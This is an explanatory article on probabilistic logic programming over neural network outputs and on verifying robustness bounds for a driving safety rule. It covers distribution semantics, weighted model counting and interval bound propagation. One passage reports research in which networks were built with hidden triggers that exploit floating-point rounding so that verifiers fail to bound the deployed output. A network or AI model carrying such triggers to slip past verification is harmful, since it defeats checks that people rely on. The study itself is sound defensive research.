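# Probabilistic logic programming over uncertain neural outputs, and what a verified robustness bound certifies

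## What does the system reason about, and what does a robustness guarantee claim?

Probabilistic logic programming is a way of drawing conclusions from uncertain statements. A programmer writes rules such as "if there is a red light, the car must brake" and attaches probabilities to the statements the rules start from. A solver computes the probability of a conclusion. In ProbLog, one such language, the programmer writes every probability into the program as a number. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) extended ProbLog into DeepProbLog, in which a neural network can supply the numbers, so the reasoning can start from a photograph.

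Researchers in neural network verification, a separate field, look for mathematical proofs that small changes to an input cannot change a network's output in some unwanted way. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) combines this work with probabilistic logical reasoning. It shows how to bound the probability of a logical conclusion under small changes to the image, and applies the method to a safety rule for driving. The usefulness of these bounds depends on the classifier outputs used to compute them.

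### Scores and probabilities

A neural classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an input, say the pixels of an image, and returns one score for each class. Training adjusts the parameters until the right class tends to get the highest score on a set of labelled examples. The raw scores make poor probabilities, because they can be negative or greater than 1 and, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, nothing forces them to add up to 1. Many classifiers therefore end with a softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

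$$\text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. It suits classes that exclude one another, such as the ten digits. For a single yes-or-no statement, a network can apply a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, to one score *s*. This turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 1.39 into 0.80. A network with several sigmoid outputs can give high values to several statements at once, and those values need not add up to 1.

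This arithmetic does not make 0.665 a reasonable degree of belief. Doubling the three scores raises the softmax output for the first class to 0.867 without changing the ranking of the classes. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) gives an example with a real photograph and VGG-16, an image classifier. The softmax output was 0.925 for the original photograph, 0.879 with every pixel value multiplied by 0.7, and 0.969 with every pixel value multiplied by 1.3. A person would presumably have no more reason to be sure of the brightest version than of the other two.

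The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's degrees of belief through bets, since beliefs can't be observed directly. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) contrasts this with a machine, whose probability is simply the output of a computation. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of some prediction method, including a doctor's risk figure and the odds on a casino's dice. On his account, such numbers are useful when they are calibrated, meaning roughly that about sixty of a hundred events rated at 0.6 occur. People have to measure whether a given network is calibrated.

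Softmax outputs still carry some information about whether an input is familiar. Critics often point out that a digit classifier shown a picture of clothing should return an unsure answer, and that softmax has no obvious mechanism for producing one. But *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) found that softmax values separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones fairly well. Across datasets and network designs, they scored from 75% to 99% on a measure where random guessing gets 50%. The logical half of the system works the same way however informative the outputs are, since DeepProbLog only requires that they have the form of a probability distribution.

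### Atoms, rules, facts and queries

The logical half works with atoms. An atom is a simple statement such as `red_light`, or `digit(image1, 3)` for "image 1 shows a 3". Four lines are enough for a small logic program:

```
red_light.
must_brake :- red_light.
must_brake :- car_in_front.
violation  :- must_brake, not brake.
```

The first line is a fact, an atom that holds without conditions. The other three are rules, in which ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". Two rules with the same left-hand side work as an "or", so either a red light or a car in front is enough for `must_brake`.

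A query is an atom whose truth we want to check. The query `must_brake` succeeds because of the first two lines. `violation` also succeeds, even though the program has no line about a car that failed to brake, because logic programs of this kind treat "not brake" as true whenever `brake` does not follow from the program. Adding the fact `brake.` makes `violation` fail. The program has no probabilities yet, so the answer to every query is yes or no.

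### Adding digits and braking for red lights

A two-stage system replaces the hand-written facts with neural network outputs. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call the first stage the concept extractor and the second the inference layer. DeepProbLog connects the stages with neural predicates, which are logical statements whose probability a neural network supplies for a given input.

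The standard teaching example is the addition of handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a well-known collection of such digits, and the question is what the two digits add up to. The program needs only two lines:

```
nn(m_digit, [X], N, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X, N).
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

Capital letters are variables. The first line connects the network `m_digit` to the atoms `digit(X, N)`, so any image X yields ten probabilities, one for each digit. The second line defines addition, so the network does not have to learn it.

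Suppose the query is whether the sum of the two digits is 1. This is true only if the images show a 0 followed by a 1, or a 1 followed by a 0. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. The remaining probability goes to larger digits, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. The system computes the probability of each of the two combinations and adds them.

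With more digits, the logical part grows quickly while the network stays the same. Two digits can sum to 17 in two ways, and five digits can do so in 4,335 ways.

The second example is a car with a dashboard camera, which Manginas and colleagues use throughout their paper. Two networks take the same image as input. One is an object detector with sigmoid outputs for "red light" and "car in front". The other is an action selector with a softmax over "brake" and "accelerate". The programmers add two rules:

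- If there is a red light or a car in front, the car brakes.
- The car accelerates exactly when it does not brake.

For one image, the outputs are 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. The query is whether both rules hold. Since accelerating is the opposite of braking, three yes-or-no questions remain (red light, car in front, brake), which makes eight combinations. Five of them satisfy the rules, namely the four in which the car brakes and the one in which it accelerates with no red light or car in front. The rules allow braking even when neither is present, so a car that always brakes would satisfy them.

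The rules in this example check an action that a network has already selected. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system in which the rules select the action. Under those rules, a pedestrian or a red light means "stop", so when the network outputs 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light, the inference layer derives the stop. A high probability means "the action agrees with the rules" in the first design and "stop" in the second, so an engineer who confuses the two will misread any guarantee about either.

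### Robustness, and what counts as a proof

Robustness is easiest to define for a plain classifier without any rules. Fix an input $x^*$ and a radius $\epsilon$ (epsilon). The perturbation set contains every input within that distance of $x^*$. In the notation of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, it is

$$D_{\epsilon,p}(x^*) = \{x : \lVert x - x^* \rVert_p \le \epsilon\}$$

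where *p* selects the way of measuring distance. A common choice is the largest change in any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 may take any value from 0.49 to 0.51, and all the other pixels may move at the same time. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Putting each one at either its upper or its lower limit already gives $2^{784}$ images, about $10^{236}$, so nobody can settle the matter by trying them all.

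The classifier is robust at $x^*$ if it assigns every input in the set the same class as $x^*$. Equivalently, that class must have a higher score than every other class for every input in the set.

A robustness guarantee covers only the small neighbourhood of one input. Designers would like to cover all the inputs that matter, but that set has no formal description, so, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains, they usually verify the neighbourhoods of the images in a test set. The guarantee also means only that the classification is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "3" is robust at every radius, which is why Manginas and colleagues count only inputs that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation.

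Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*, and the winning class leads its only rival by $2a - b$. At $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the lead is 0.6. If each pixel may move by up to 0.1, the lead can shrink by at most $2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3$, so it never falls below 0.3. This proves that the same class wins for all of the infinitely many images in that range, whereas testing could check only finitely many of them.

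If each pixel can move by up to 0.21, the lead can shrink by 0.63 and the classifier fails, but only in a corner that takes up about 0.13% of the perturbation set. Someone who tests a hundred random images from this set will miss that corner 88% of the time. Real attackers follow the slope of the score and would find the corner at once here, but they have no such assurance with thousands of pixels and a strongly curved score function. A successful attack disproves robustness, but the classifier may still be vulnerable if no attack succeeds.

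A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a robustness claim is true. Szász and colleagues allow it to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". They call a verifier *sound* if the claim is true whenever it returns "true", and *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the claim is true. As they point out, an attack program that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete by this definition, because a robust network has no counterexamples, even though its "true" proves nothing. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a complete verifier must produce either a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Soundness is essential for safety because an unsound verifier can miss real violations, whereas a sound but incomplete one will raise some false alarms.

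Many verifiers work by computing a range for the output. Suppose the true range of an output over the perturbation set is 0.55 to 0.80. A complete method finds this range exactly, as *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes. An incomplete method replaces the parts of the network that are hard to analyze with simpler approximations, a step called relaxation, and returns a range that contains the true one but may be wider, perhaps 0.48 to 0.86. When checking whether the output stays above 0.5, the complete method returns "true" and the incomplete one returns "unknown". If the wider range had started at 0.52, the incomplete method would also have proved the claim, and its proof would have been just as valid.

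People accept the wider ranges because exact answers take a lot of computation. The time needed for complete verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons and six layers for networks not trained with verification in mind.

Even a sound verifier's guarantee may not hold for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues stress that verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ equals 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ equals 1. The team built networks with hidden triggers that respond to such quirks of the hardware and software, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the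 deployed output correctly. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the result shows that the gap can be exploited, but not how often it causes errors by accident.

### A verifier's report on the car

For the car, Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if the lowest probability that the rules hold, over the whole perturbation set, is greater than 0.5. A verifier could then report that the probability of the safety rule holding stays above 0.5.

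A cautious reader would take this sentence to mean only that, for every image in the set, a certain formula applied to four network outputs gives a number above 0.5. An engineer might take it as an assurance that the car will brake at the red light in the picture, and a regulator might take it to mean that cars in situations like this one obey the rule more often than not. The cautious reader would still have to ask how the formula combines 0.6 for a red light with 0.8 for a car in front, what in the image the "red light" output responds to, and what the car does when the number is 0.51.

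## How does a query get a probability from neural outputs?

The method for combining 0.6 for a red light with 0.8 for a car in front is older than DeepProbLog and originally had nothing to do with neural networks. Poole (1993), in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, wanted to work out which faults best explain a device's behaviour. Sato (1995), in *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics*, wanted logic programs that could learn from examples. Both put all the uncertainty into a list of basic choices and kept the rules certain. The resulting definition of a query's probability is still called "distribution semantics", Sato's name for it.

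### From basic choices to one number

A burglar alarm is the usual example. This version comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, the first paper on the language:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.4::hears_alarm(john).
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
calls(X) :- hears_alarm(X), alarm.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The number before a double colon is the probability that the fact is true, so there is a burglary with probability 0.1. The four facts are independent. By the first rule, a person calls if the alarm goes off and that person hears it. The query is whether Mary calls.

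To answer the query, we go through every way the four facts could turn out. Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, call a choice of one outcome for each fact a "total choice". Four facts allow sixteen total choices. Because the facts are independent, the probability of a total choice is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. Suppose there is a burglary and no earthquake, and Mary hears the alarm but John does not. This total choice has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

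Once the total choice is made, the rules determine whether each remaining atom is true or false, and the complete assignment is the model of the total choice. Many authors, including Sato and Kameya in *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-Statistical Modeling*, call such a model a possible world. In the model of this total choice, the alarm goes off, Mary calls and John does not.

Mary calls in six of the sixteen models. Their probabilities add up to 0.14, which is the answer. For any query *q*, the definition is

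$$P(q) = \sum_{\theta \,:\, q \in M(\theta)} P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta) = \prod_{f \in \theta} p_f \prod_{f \notin \theta} (1 - p_f)$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is a total choice, written as the set of probabilistic facts it makes true. $M(\theta)$ is the set of atoms that are true in the model of $\theta$, and $p_f$ is the probability written in front of fact *f*. The formula assumes that every total choice has exactly one model. This holds for all programs without circular rules, but a cycle that passes through a "not" can leave a total choice with several models or none.

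The probability that the alarm goes off is 0.28. Adding the probabilities of its possible causes, 0.1 for a burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake, is quicker but gives 0.3, which is too high because it double-counts the case where both happen. In the car example, adding would give "red light or car in front" a probability of 1.4.

Poole does add up reasons, which he calls explanations, but he requires that two rules for the same atom never apply at once. One of his examples is a chain of three inverters, components that turn "on" into "off" and the reverse. Each inverter works with probability 0.95, is shorted with probability 0.03 (passing its input on unchanged) and is blown with probability 0.02 (its output is always off). The input to the chain is off half the time. If all three inverters work, an input that is off produces an output that is on, so if both are off, that indicates a fault.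 Poole lists eight explanations for both being off, with a total probability of 0.05996. One of them is that the input is off and the third inverter is blown, which has probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. This explanation covers nine total choices, since the states of the other two inverters don't matter. As long as explanations don't overlap, adding their probabilities gives the same result as the longer sum over total choices, with less arithmetic.

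The independence of the facts is an extra assumption, since Sato's definition allows any joint distribution over them. In his example, two facts have probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 but are true together with probability 0.1, where independence would require 0.2. An atom that follows from either fact then has probability 0.8, instead of 0.7 under independence.

### Letting a network supply the numbers

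DeepProbLog adds two constructs to this scheme. A *neural fact* is a probabilistic fact whose number comes from a network with a single sigmoid output. For the car, it could look like this:

```
nn(m_light, [X]) :: red_light(X).
```

A *neural annotated disjunction* is the counterpart for softmax outputs. An ordinary annotated disjunction lists mutually exclusive alternatives with their probabilities, such as 0.4 for no earthquake, 0.4 for a mild one and 0.2 for a severe one. In the neural version, a network provides the list, as `m_digit` does for the ten digits. A total choice also includes one alternative from every annotated disjunction, and the probability of that alternative becomes a factor in the product. The others add no factors, because reading an image as a 3 already excludes the other nine digits.

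Take two images of handwritten digits. The network gives the first a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6. There are four total choices with a probability above zero:

| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum of the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 13 |
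| 8 | 6 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 14 |

Each sum here comes from only one row, so its probability is that row's probability. For the query "is the sum greater than 10?", we add the probabilities of the last two rows and get 0.10. In the earlier example, two combinations give a sum of 1, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Connecting several networks to one atom takes some care. Cozman and Mauá point out that if a program contains both `0.5::r` and `0.6::r`, *r* gets a probability of 0.8, because it is false only when both facts fail (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Two red-light detectors with outputs of 0.5 and 0.6 would likewise produce a fairly high probability of 0.8, although neither output is high. Cozman and Mauá consider it good practice to let each atom appear in only one probabilistic fact, so that the number in front of it is its probability.

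For a fixed image, DeepProbLog runs the network and puts its outputs in the program in place of the network's name, leaving an ordinary ProbLog program. De Smet, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*, describe their extension of DeepProbLog as conditioned, in a sense, on the network inputs. Changing one pixel may change the numbers in the program but not its rules, so a perturbation set produces a family of ordinary programs that differ only in their numbers.

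*DeepSWIP* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) proves that this replacement leaves the probability of every query unchanged. In one of its examples, a network looks at a picture of a road and gives 0.30 for free-flowing traffic and 0.70 for a queue. The program also has two handwritten facts, rain with probability 0.20 and roadworks with probability 0.10. Rain and roadworks together cause an incident, which therefore has probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The road is congested if there is a queue or an incident. The calculation treats the network's outputs the same way as the handwritten probabilities, so the probability of congestion is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.706.

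Every total choice has the same probability before and after the replacement because the numbers are the same, and it leads to the same model because the rules are the same. The two sums therefore have identical terms.

Habib and colleagues assume that each total choice has exactly one *supported* model, a model in which every true derived atom has a rule whose conditions hold. Programs without circular rules meet this condition, but some harmless programs with circular rules don't. For example, if Ann smokes whenever Bob does and vice versa, there are two supported models, one in which both smoke and one in which neither does. ProbLog rules out circular support and uses the model in which neither smokes. The argument seems to apply to such programs too, since it only requires a fixed way to get from each total choice to one model.

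Habib and colleagues stress that the theorem does not show whether the network's outputs are accurate. In a traffic simulation, they kept the rules fixed and added increasing noise to the sensor readings fed to a network. The estimated average traffic throughput was about 2% too low with the least noise and about 4% too low with the most.

### Counting assignments, and why it is hard

Going through total choices one at a time is infeasible for larger programs. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million total choices, and a hundred allow about $10^{30}$. ProbLog therefore turns the question into one about a logical formula.

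Manhaeve and colleagues describe the steps for the alarm. First, ProbLog keeps only the parts of the program that can affect the query, so the fact about John disappears. It then rewrites the rest as a formula: Mary calls exactly when she hears the alarm and there is a burglary or an earthquake. The probability of the query is the *weighted model count* of this formula together with the query. For a formula $\varphi$ (phi) whose symbols are all independent, the count is

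$$\text{WMC}(\varphi) = \sum_{\omega \models \varphi} \; \prod_{v \text{ true in } \omega} p(v) \prod_{v \text{ false in } \omega} (1 - p(v))$$

where $\omega$ (omega) runs over the assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula. Only the uncertain symbols carry probabilities, and derived atoms such as `calls(mary)` add no factor. Three assignments remain in which Mary calls. They have weights 0.09 (earthquake only), 0.04 (burglary only) and 0.01 (both), which again makes 0.14.

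Expressing a query's probability as a weighted model count doesn't make it easy to compute. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P. A typical problem in this class is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. If there are *n* symbols and every probability is 0.5, each assignment has weight $1/2^n$, so the weighted count is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$. The driving rules, for instance, allow five of eight combinations, so their weighted count would be 5/8. A fast method for weighted counts would therefore also count satisfying assignments quickly. Even deciding whether a formula has at least one satisfying assignment is a standard hard problem, with no known method that is fast for every formula.

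*Knowledge compilation* deals with this by doing the hard computation in advance. A compiler rewrites the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes. The inputs of an "and" node share no symbols, so their probabilities multiply. The inputs of an "or" node can never be true together, so their probabilities add. Burglary and earthquake can both be true, so the compiler rewrites "burglary or earthquake" as "earthquake, or else burglary without an earthquake". Its probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and multiplying by 0.5 for Mary hearing the alarm gives 0.14.

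Replacing every "and" with a multiplication, every "or" with an addition and every "not *x*" with 1 − *x* gives an *arithmetic circuit*. The probabilities go in at the bottom and the query's probability comes out at the top.

Compilation can be very slow, and the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. (Some systems avoid this by keeping only a few of the query's proofs, which makes the answer approximate.) But the circuit depends only on the rules and the query, so one compilation works for every image. Each new image requires one run of the network and one pass through the circuit.

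### The driving rules as a polynomial

For the car, the rules are already a formula, so compilation can start at once. Write *b* for the probability of braking, *a* for accelerating, *r* for a red light and *c* for a car in front. In the example, these are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The five combinations that satisfy the rules have these probabilities:

| Action | Red light | Car in front | Probability |
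|---|---|---|---|
| brake | yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| brake | yes | no | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.084 |
| brake | no | yes | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| brake | no | no | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056 |
| accelerate | no | no | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 |

The four rows with braking cover every possible state of the road, so together they simply contribute *b*. The last row contributes *a* times the probability that the road is clear. This gives the polynomial that Manginas and colleagues obtain from their compiled circuit:

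$$P(\text{rules hold}) = b + a\,(1 - r)(1 - c)$$

With the numbers above, it comes to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

This value depends on treating "brake" and "accelerate" as two alternatives of one annotated disjunction. The general formula for weighted model counting in the paper by Manginas and colleagues treats every symbol as independent. Applied literally to all four symbols, it would also give some probability to a car that both brakes and accelerates, and some to a car that does neither, though both cases break the rule that the car accelerates exactly when it does not brake. The probability that the rules hold would then be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4972. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the same image would fail the robustness test before any perturbation. The polynomial agrees with the table because it has no factors for "not braking" or "not accelerating".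 It still treats the red light and the car in front as independent symbols, even though both outputs come from the same image.

The polynomial also shows that the object detector matters little here. The product (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) lies between 0 and 1, so whatever the detector outputs for this image, the probability that the rules hold lies between *b* = 0.7 and *b* + *a* = 1. If the braking output stays above 0.5 throughout the perturbation set, the image passes the test regardless of the detector's outputs.

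### A straight line in each variable

If we fix all the probabilities but one, the result is a linear function of the remaining one. With the other outputs as above, the polynomial becomes 0.76 − 0.06*r* for the red-light output and 0.82 − 0.12*c* for the car-in-front output. Braking and accelerating have to change together because they add up to 1, but substituting 1 − *b* for *a* still gives a linear function, 0.08 + 0.92*b*.

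Habib and colleagues give the general reason. Each term of a weighted model count contains a given symbol's probability at most once, as either *p* or 1 − *p*, so the count is a multilinear polynomial, with no squares or higher powers of *p*.

Multilinearity makes it easy to predict the effect of changing one input. Manhaeve and colleagues use the circuit to compute the slope of a query's probability with respect to each input, which they need to train the network. For Mary's call, the slope with respect to the earthquake's probability is 0.45. This slope is the same for large and small changes because the relationship is linear, so raising the earthquake's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the call's probability from 0.14 to exactly 0.185.

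Changing two outputs at once can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In the driving example, lowering the red-light output by 0.1 adds 0.006 to the result, and lowering the car-in-front output by 0.1 adds 0.012. Lowering both adds 0.021 rather than 0.018, because the polynomial multiplies the two variables.

The probability of a conditional query is also not linear in the network's output, because the solver divides one weighted model count by another. In the traffic program, an incident has probability 0.02 and always causes congestion, so the probability of an incident *given* that the road is congested is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98*s*), where *s* is the queue probability. At *s* = 0.70 this is about 0.028, and a change of 0.01 in *s* barely moves it. But when the network is almost sure that there is no queue, raising *s* from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the probability of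 an incident from 0.67 to 0.51. Habib and colleagues show that this sensitivity can grow in proportion to one divided by the probability of the evidence, so it is greatest when the network considered the evidence very unlikely.

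## How is a bound on the query probability verified?

For a single image, the driving polynomial gives one number, such as 0.724. A robustness guarantee needs the lowest and highest values of that number over the whole perturbation set. Manginas and colleagues state the goal as an interval:

$$\left[\;\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x'),\;\; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x')\;\right]$$

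Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ ranges over all images within distance $\epsilon$ of it, and $p(y \mid x')$ is the query's probability for $x'$. In the driving example, only the lower end matters, because it has to stay above 0.5. In digit addition, the system computes a probability for every possible sum, so the lowest probability of the correct sum has to exceed the highest probability of every other sum.

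The work can naturally be split into two stages. First, a neural network verifier bounds each network output separately. For example, it may bound the red-light output between 0.3 and 0.4. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension for each output. The second stage searches for the lowest and highest values of the polynomial on that box.

### Searching the corners

A multilinear polynomial reaches its minimum and maximum over the box at corners, where every output sits at one end of its range. If only the red-light output varies, the polynomial is a straight line, so at least one end of that output's range gives a value no higher than the starting value. Moving the output to that end, and then doing the same with each of the others in turn, leads to a corner where the value is no higher than at the start. This works from any starting point, so no point in the box has a value below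 that of the lowest corner. The same argument with the directions reversed covers the maximum.

With *n* outputs the box has $2^n$ corners, so the driving example has sixteen, but we can find the minimum without trying them all. Raising the braking output *b* or the accelerating output *a* never lowers $b + a(1-r)(1-c)$, and raising the red-light output *r* or the car-in-front output *c* never increases it. The minimum is therefore at the corner with the lowest *b* and *a* and the highest *r* and *c*.

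This shortcut does not work for other rules. Suppose the query is whether exactly one of two independent statements is true. If their probabilities are *p* and *q*, the polynomial is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. If both range from 0.3 to 0.8, the result is 0.42 when both are at 0.3, 0.32 when both are at 0.8, and 0.62 when one is at each end. Raising *p* increases the result if *q* is below 0.5 and decreases it if *q* is above 0.5. When both equal 0.5, changing either one alone has no effect, so someone who tested the outputs one at a time from there would wrongly conclude that the query was stable.

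In the worst case, an exact method has to consider every corner. A digit classifier has ten outputs, so two images give $2^{20}$ corners (about a million) and five give $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$). Each corner requires its own weighted model count.

Manginas and colleagues prove that a decision (yes-or-no) version of this computation is NP^PP-complete. NP is the class of decision problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. NP^PP contains problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check given answers to PP questions. Here the proposed solution is a corner, and the check is whether the query's probability there passes a given threshold. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

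Other tasks that combine a choice with a probability calculation have the same difficulty. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a supply-chain manager who must choose a route that secures enough material for production. This requires searching over routes and using probabilistic inference to test each candidate.

Once the rules are compiled into an arithmetic circuit, a single pass through it gives the value at any corner. An exact method would still have to search over the corners for every image, a problem that Manginas and colleagues describe as NP-hard. They avoid this search by using a relaxation, which still needs the compiled circuit. Replacing the exact count with an approximate one would not necessarily be easier, because even approximating a weighted model count with probabilistic guarantees is NP-hard, according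 to *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024).

### Passing intervals through the network

The relaxation, called *interval bound propagation*, runs the network's usual calculation with an interval in place of each number. A pixel at 0.50 with a radius of 0.01 becomes [0.49, 0.51], and every later operation takes intervals as input and produces intervals as output.

The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. When one interval is subtracted from another, the result runs from the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second to the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second. Multiplying an interval by a weight scales both ends, and also swaps them if the weight is negative. Functions that never decrease, such as the sigmoid and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0), apply to each end separately.

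A tiny network shows how this works and where it loses precision. The input has two pixels, *a* between 0.45 and 0.55 and *b* between 0.35 and 0.45. One neuron computes *a* + *b*, which lies in [0.80, 1.00], and another computes *a* − *b*, which lies in [0.00, 0.20]. Neither value can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing. If the output is the first neuron minus the second, interval arithmetic gives [0.60, 1.00].

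But (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) equals 2*b*, which lies in [0.70, 0.90], so the computed interval contains the true one and is twice as wide. The lower end of 0.60 would require *a* + *b* to be at its minimum (*a* = 0.45, *b* = 0.35) while *a* − *b* is at its maximum (*a* = 0.55, *b* = 0.35), and *a* cannot have both values. The computed interval is too wide because the neurons' intervals don't capture that the two neurons share their pixels.

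This is the *dependency problem*. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* identifies it as the main cause of overestimation and notes that the results can become unmanageably wide as the number of layers grows. One remedy is symbolic propagation, which carries formulas in terms of the pixels instead of intervals. In the tiny network, the two occurrences of *a* would cancel and the verifier would find the true range. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output. This prevents such cancellation, so symbolic methods also need approximations there.

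Floating-point rounding errors can also make an interval slightly too narrow. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes a verifier that always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. This accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation but not in the deployed network's.

### One graph for the network and the rules

An arithmetic circuit consists of additions, subtractions and multiplications, which neural networks also use. Manginas and colleagues therefore attach the circuit to the end of the network as extra layers. In the car example, both networks take the same image, their outputs are combined into one list, and the circuit uses that list to compute the probability that the rules hold.

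The team builds this combined system in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and exports it to ONNX, a file format that most verifiers accept. The verifier auto_LiRPA then computes an interval for the final probability from the pixel intervals. This approach needs no new verifier for logic programs, and it should work for any probabilistic system that a compiler can turn into such a circuit.

Suppose the verifier has reached the end of the two driving networks and found these ranges: braking in [0.6, 0.9], accelerating in [0.1, 0.4] and red light in [0.3, 0.4]. To keep the arithmetic short, let the car-in-front output stay at 0.1. The circuit then does the following:

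| Step | Interval |
|---|---|
| no red light, 1 − *r* | [0.6, 0.7] |
| no car in front, 1 − *c* | 0.9 |
| road clear, (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) | [0.54, 0.63] |
| accelerating on a clear road, *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) | [0.054, 0.252] |
| rules hold, *b* + *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) | [0.654, 1.152] |

The answer is sound, since the true range lies inside it, but it also includes probabilities above 1. The upper end comes from a braking output of 0.9 and an accelerating output of 0.4. No image can produce that pair, because the two outputs come from one softmax and always add up to 1. The lower end is impossible for the same reason, since it combines 0.6 for braking with 0.1 for accelerating.

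Requiring the two outputs to add up to 1 changes both ends. If *k* is the probability that the road is clear, the polynomial becomes $b + (1-b)k$. It rises with both *b* and *k*, so its minimum is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.54 = 0.816$ and its maximum is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.63 = 0.963$. The true range over the perturbation set may be narrower still, because the red-light output comes from the same image, and its worst value need not occur together with the worst value for braking.

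Searching the corners of the free box also gives 0.654 and 1.152, because each output occurs only once in the polynomial and interval arithmetic adds no error in that case. The impossible values come from the box itself. Manginas and colleagues describe the exact search using the same kind of box, which has a separate range for each network output, so "exact" there means exact for the box, not for the images.

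Interval arithmetic depends on how we write the formula, which suggests a cheap improvement for this example. The rules fail only when the car accelerates although there is a red light or a car in front. Since braking and accelerating add up to 1, the probability that the rules hold is also

$$1 - a\,\bigl(1 - (1-r)(1-c)\bigr)$$

With the ranges above, the inner bracket lies in [0.37, 0.46], its product with *a* lies in [0.037, 0.184], and the result lies in [0.816, 0.963]. The formula doesn't contain the probability of braking, so there is no separate braking interval that could be inconsistent with the one for accelerating. Replacing *a* with 1 − *b* in the original polynomial would not have helped, because *b* would then occur twice and interval arithmetic would treat the two occurrences as unrelated.

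The loss can change the verifier's result. Let braking lie in [0.42, 0.80], accelerating in [0.20, 0.58] and the red light in [0.6, 0.7], with the car-in-front output fixed at 0.5. If the outputs can vary independently within these intervals, the lower bound is $0.42 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.45$, so the verifier cannot prove that the probability stays above 0.5. If braking and accelerating must add up to 1, the bound rises to $0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.15 = 0.507$ and the image passes. The first failure therefore comes from the loose bound and is not evidence that the system is fragile.

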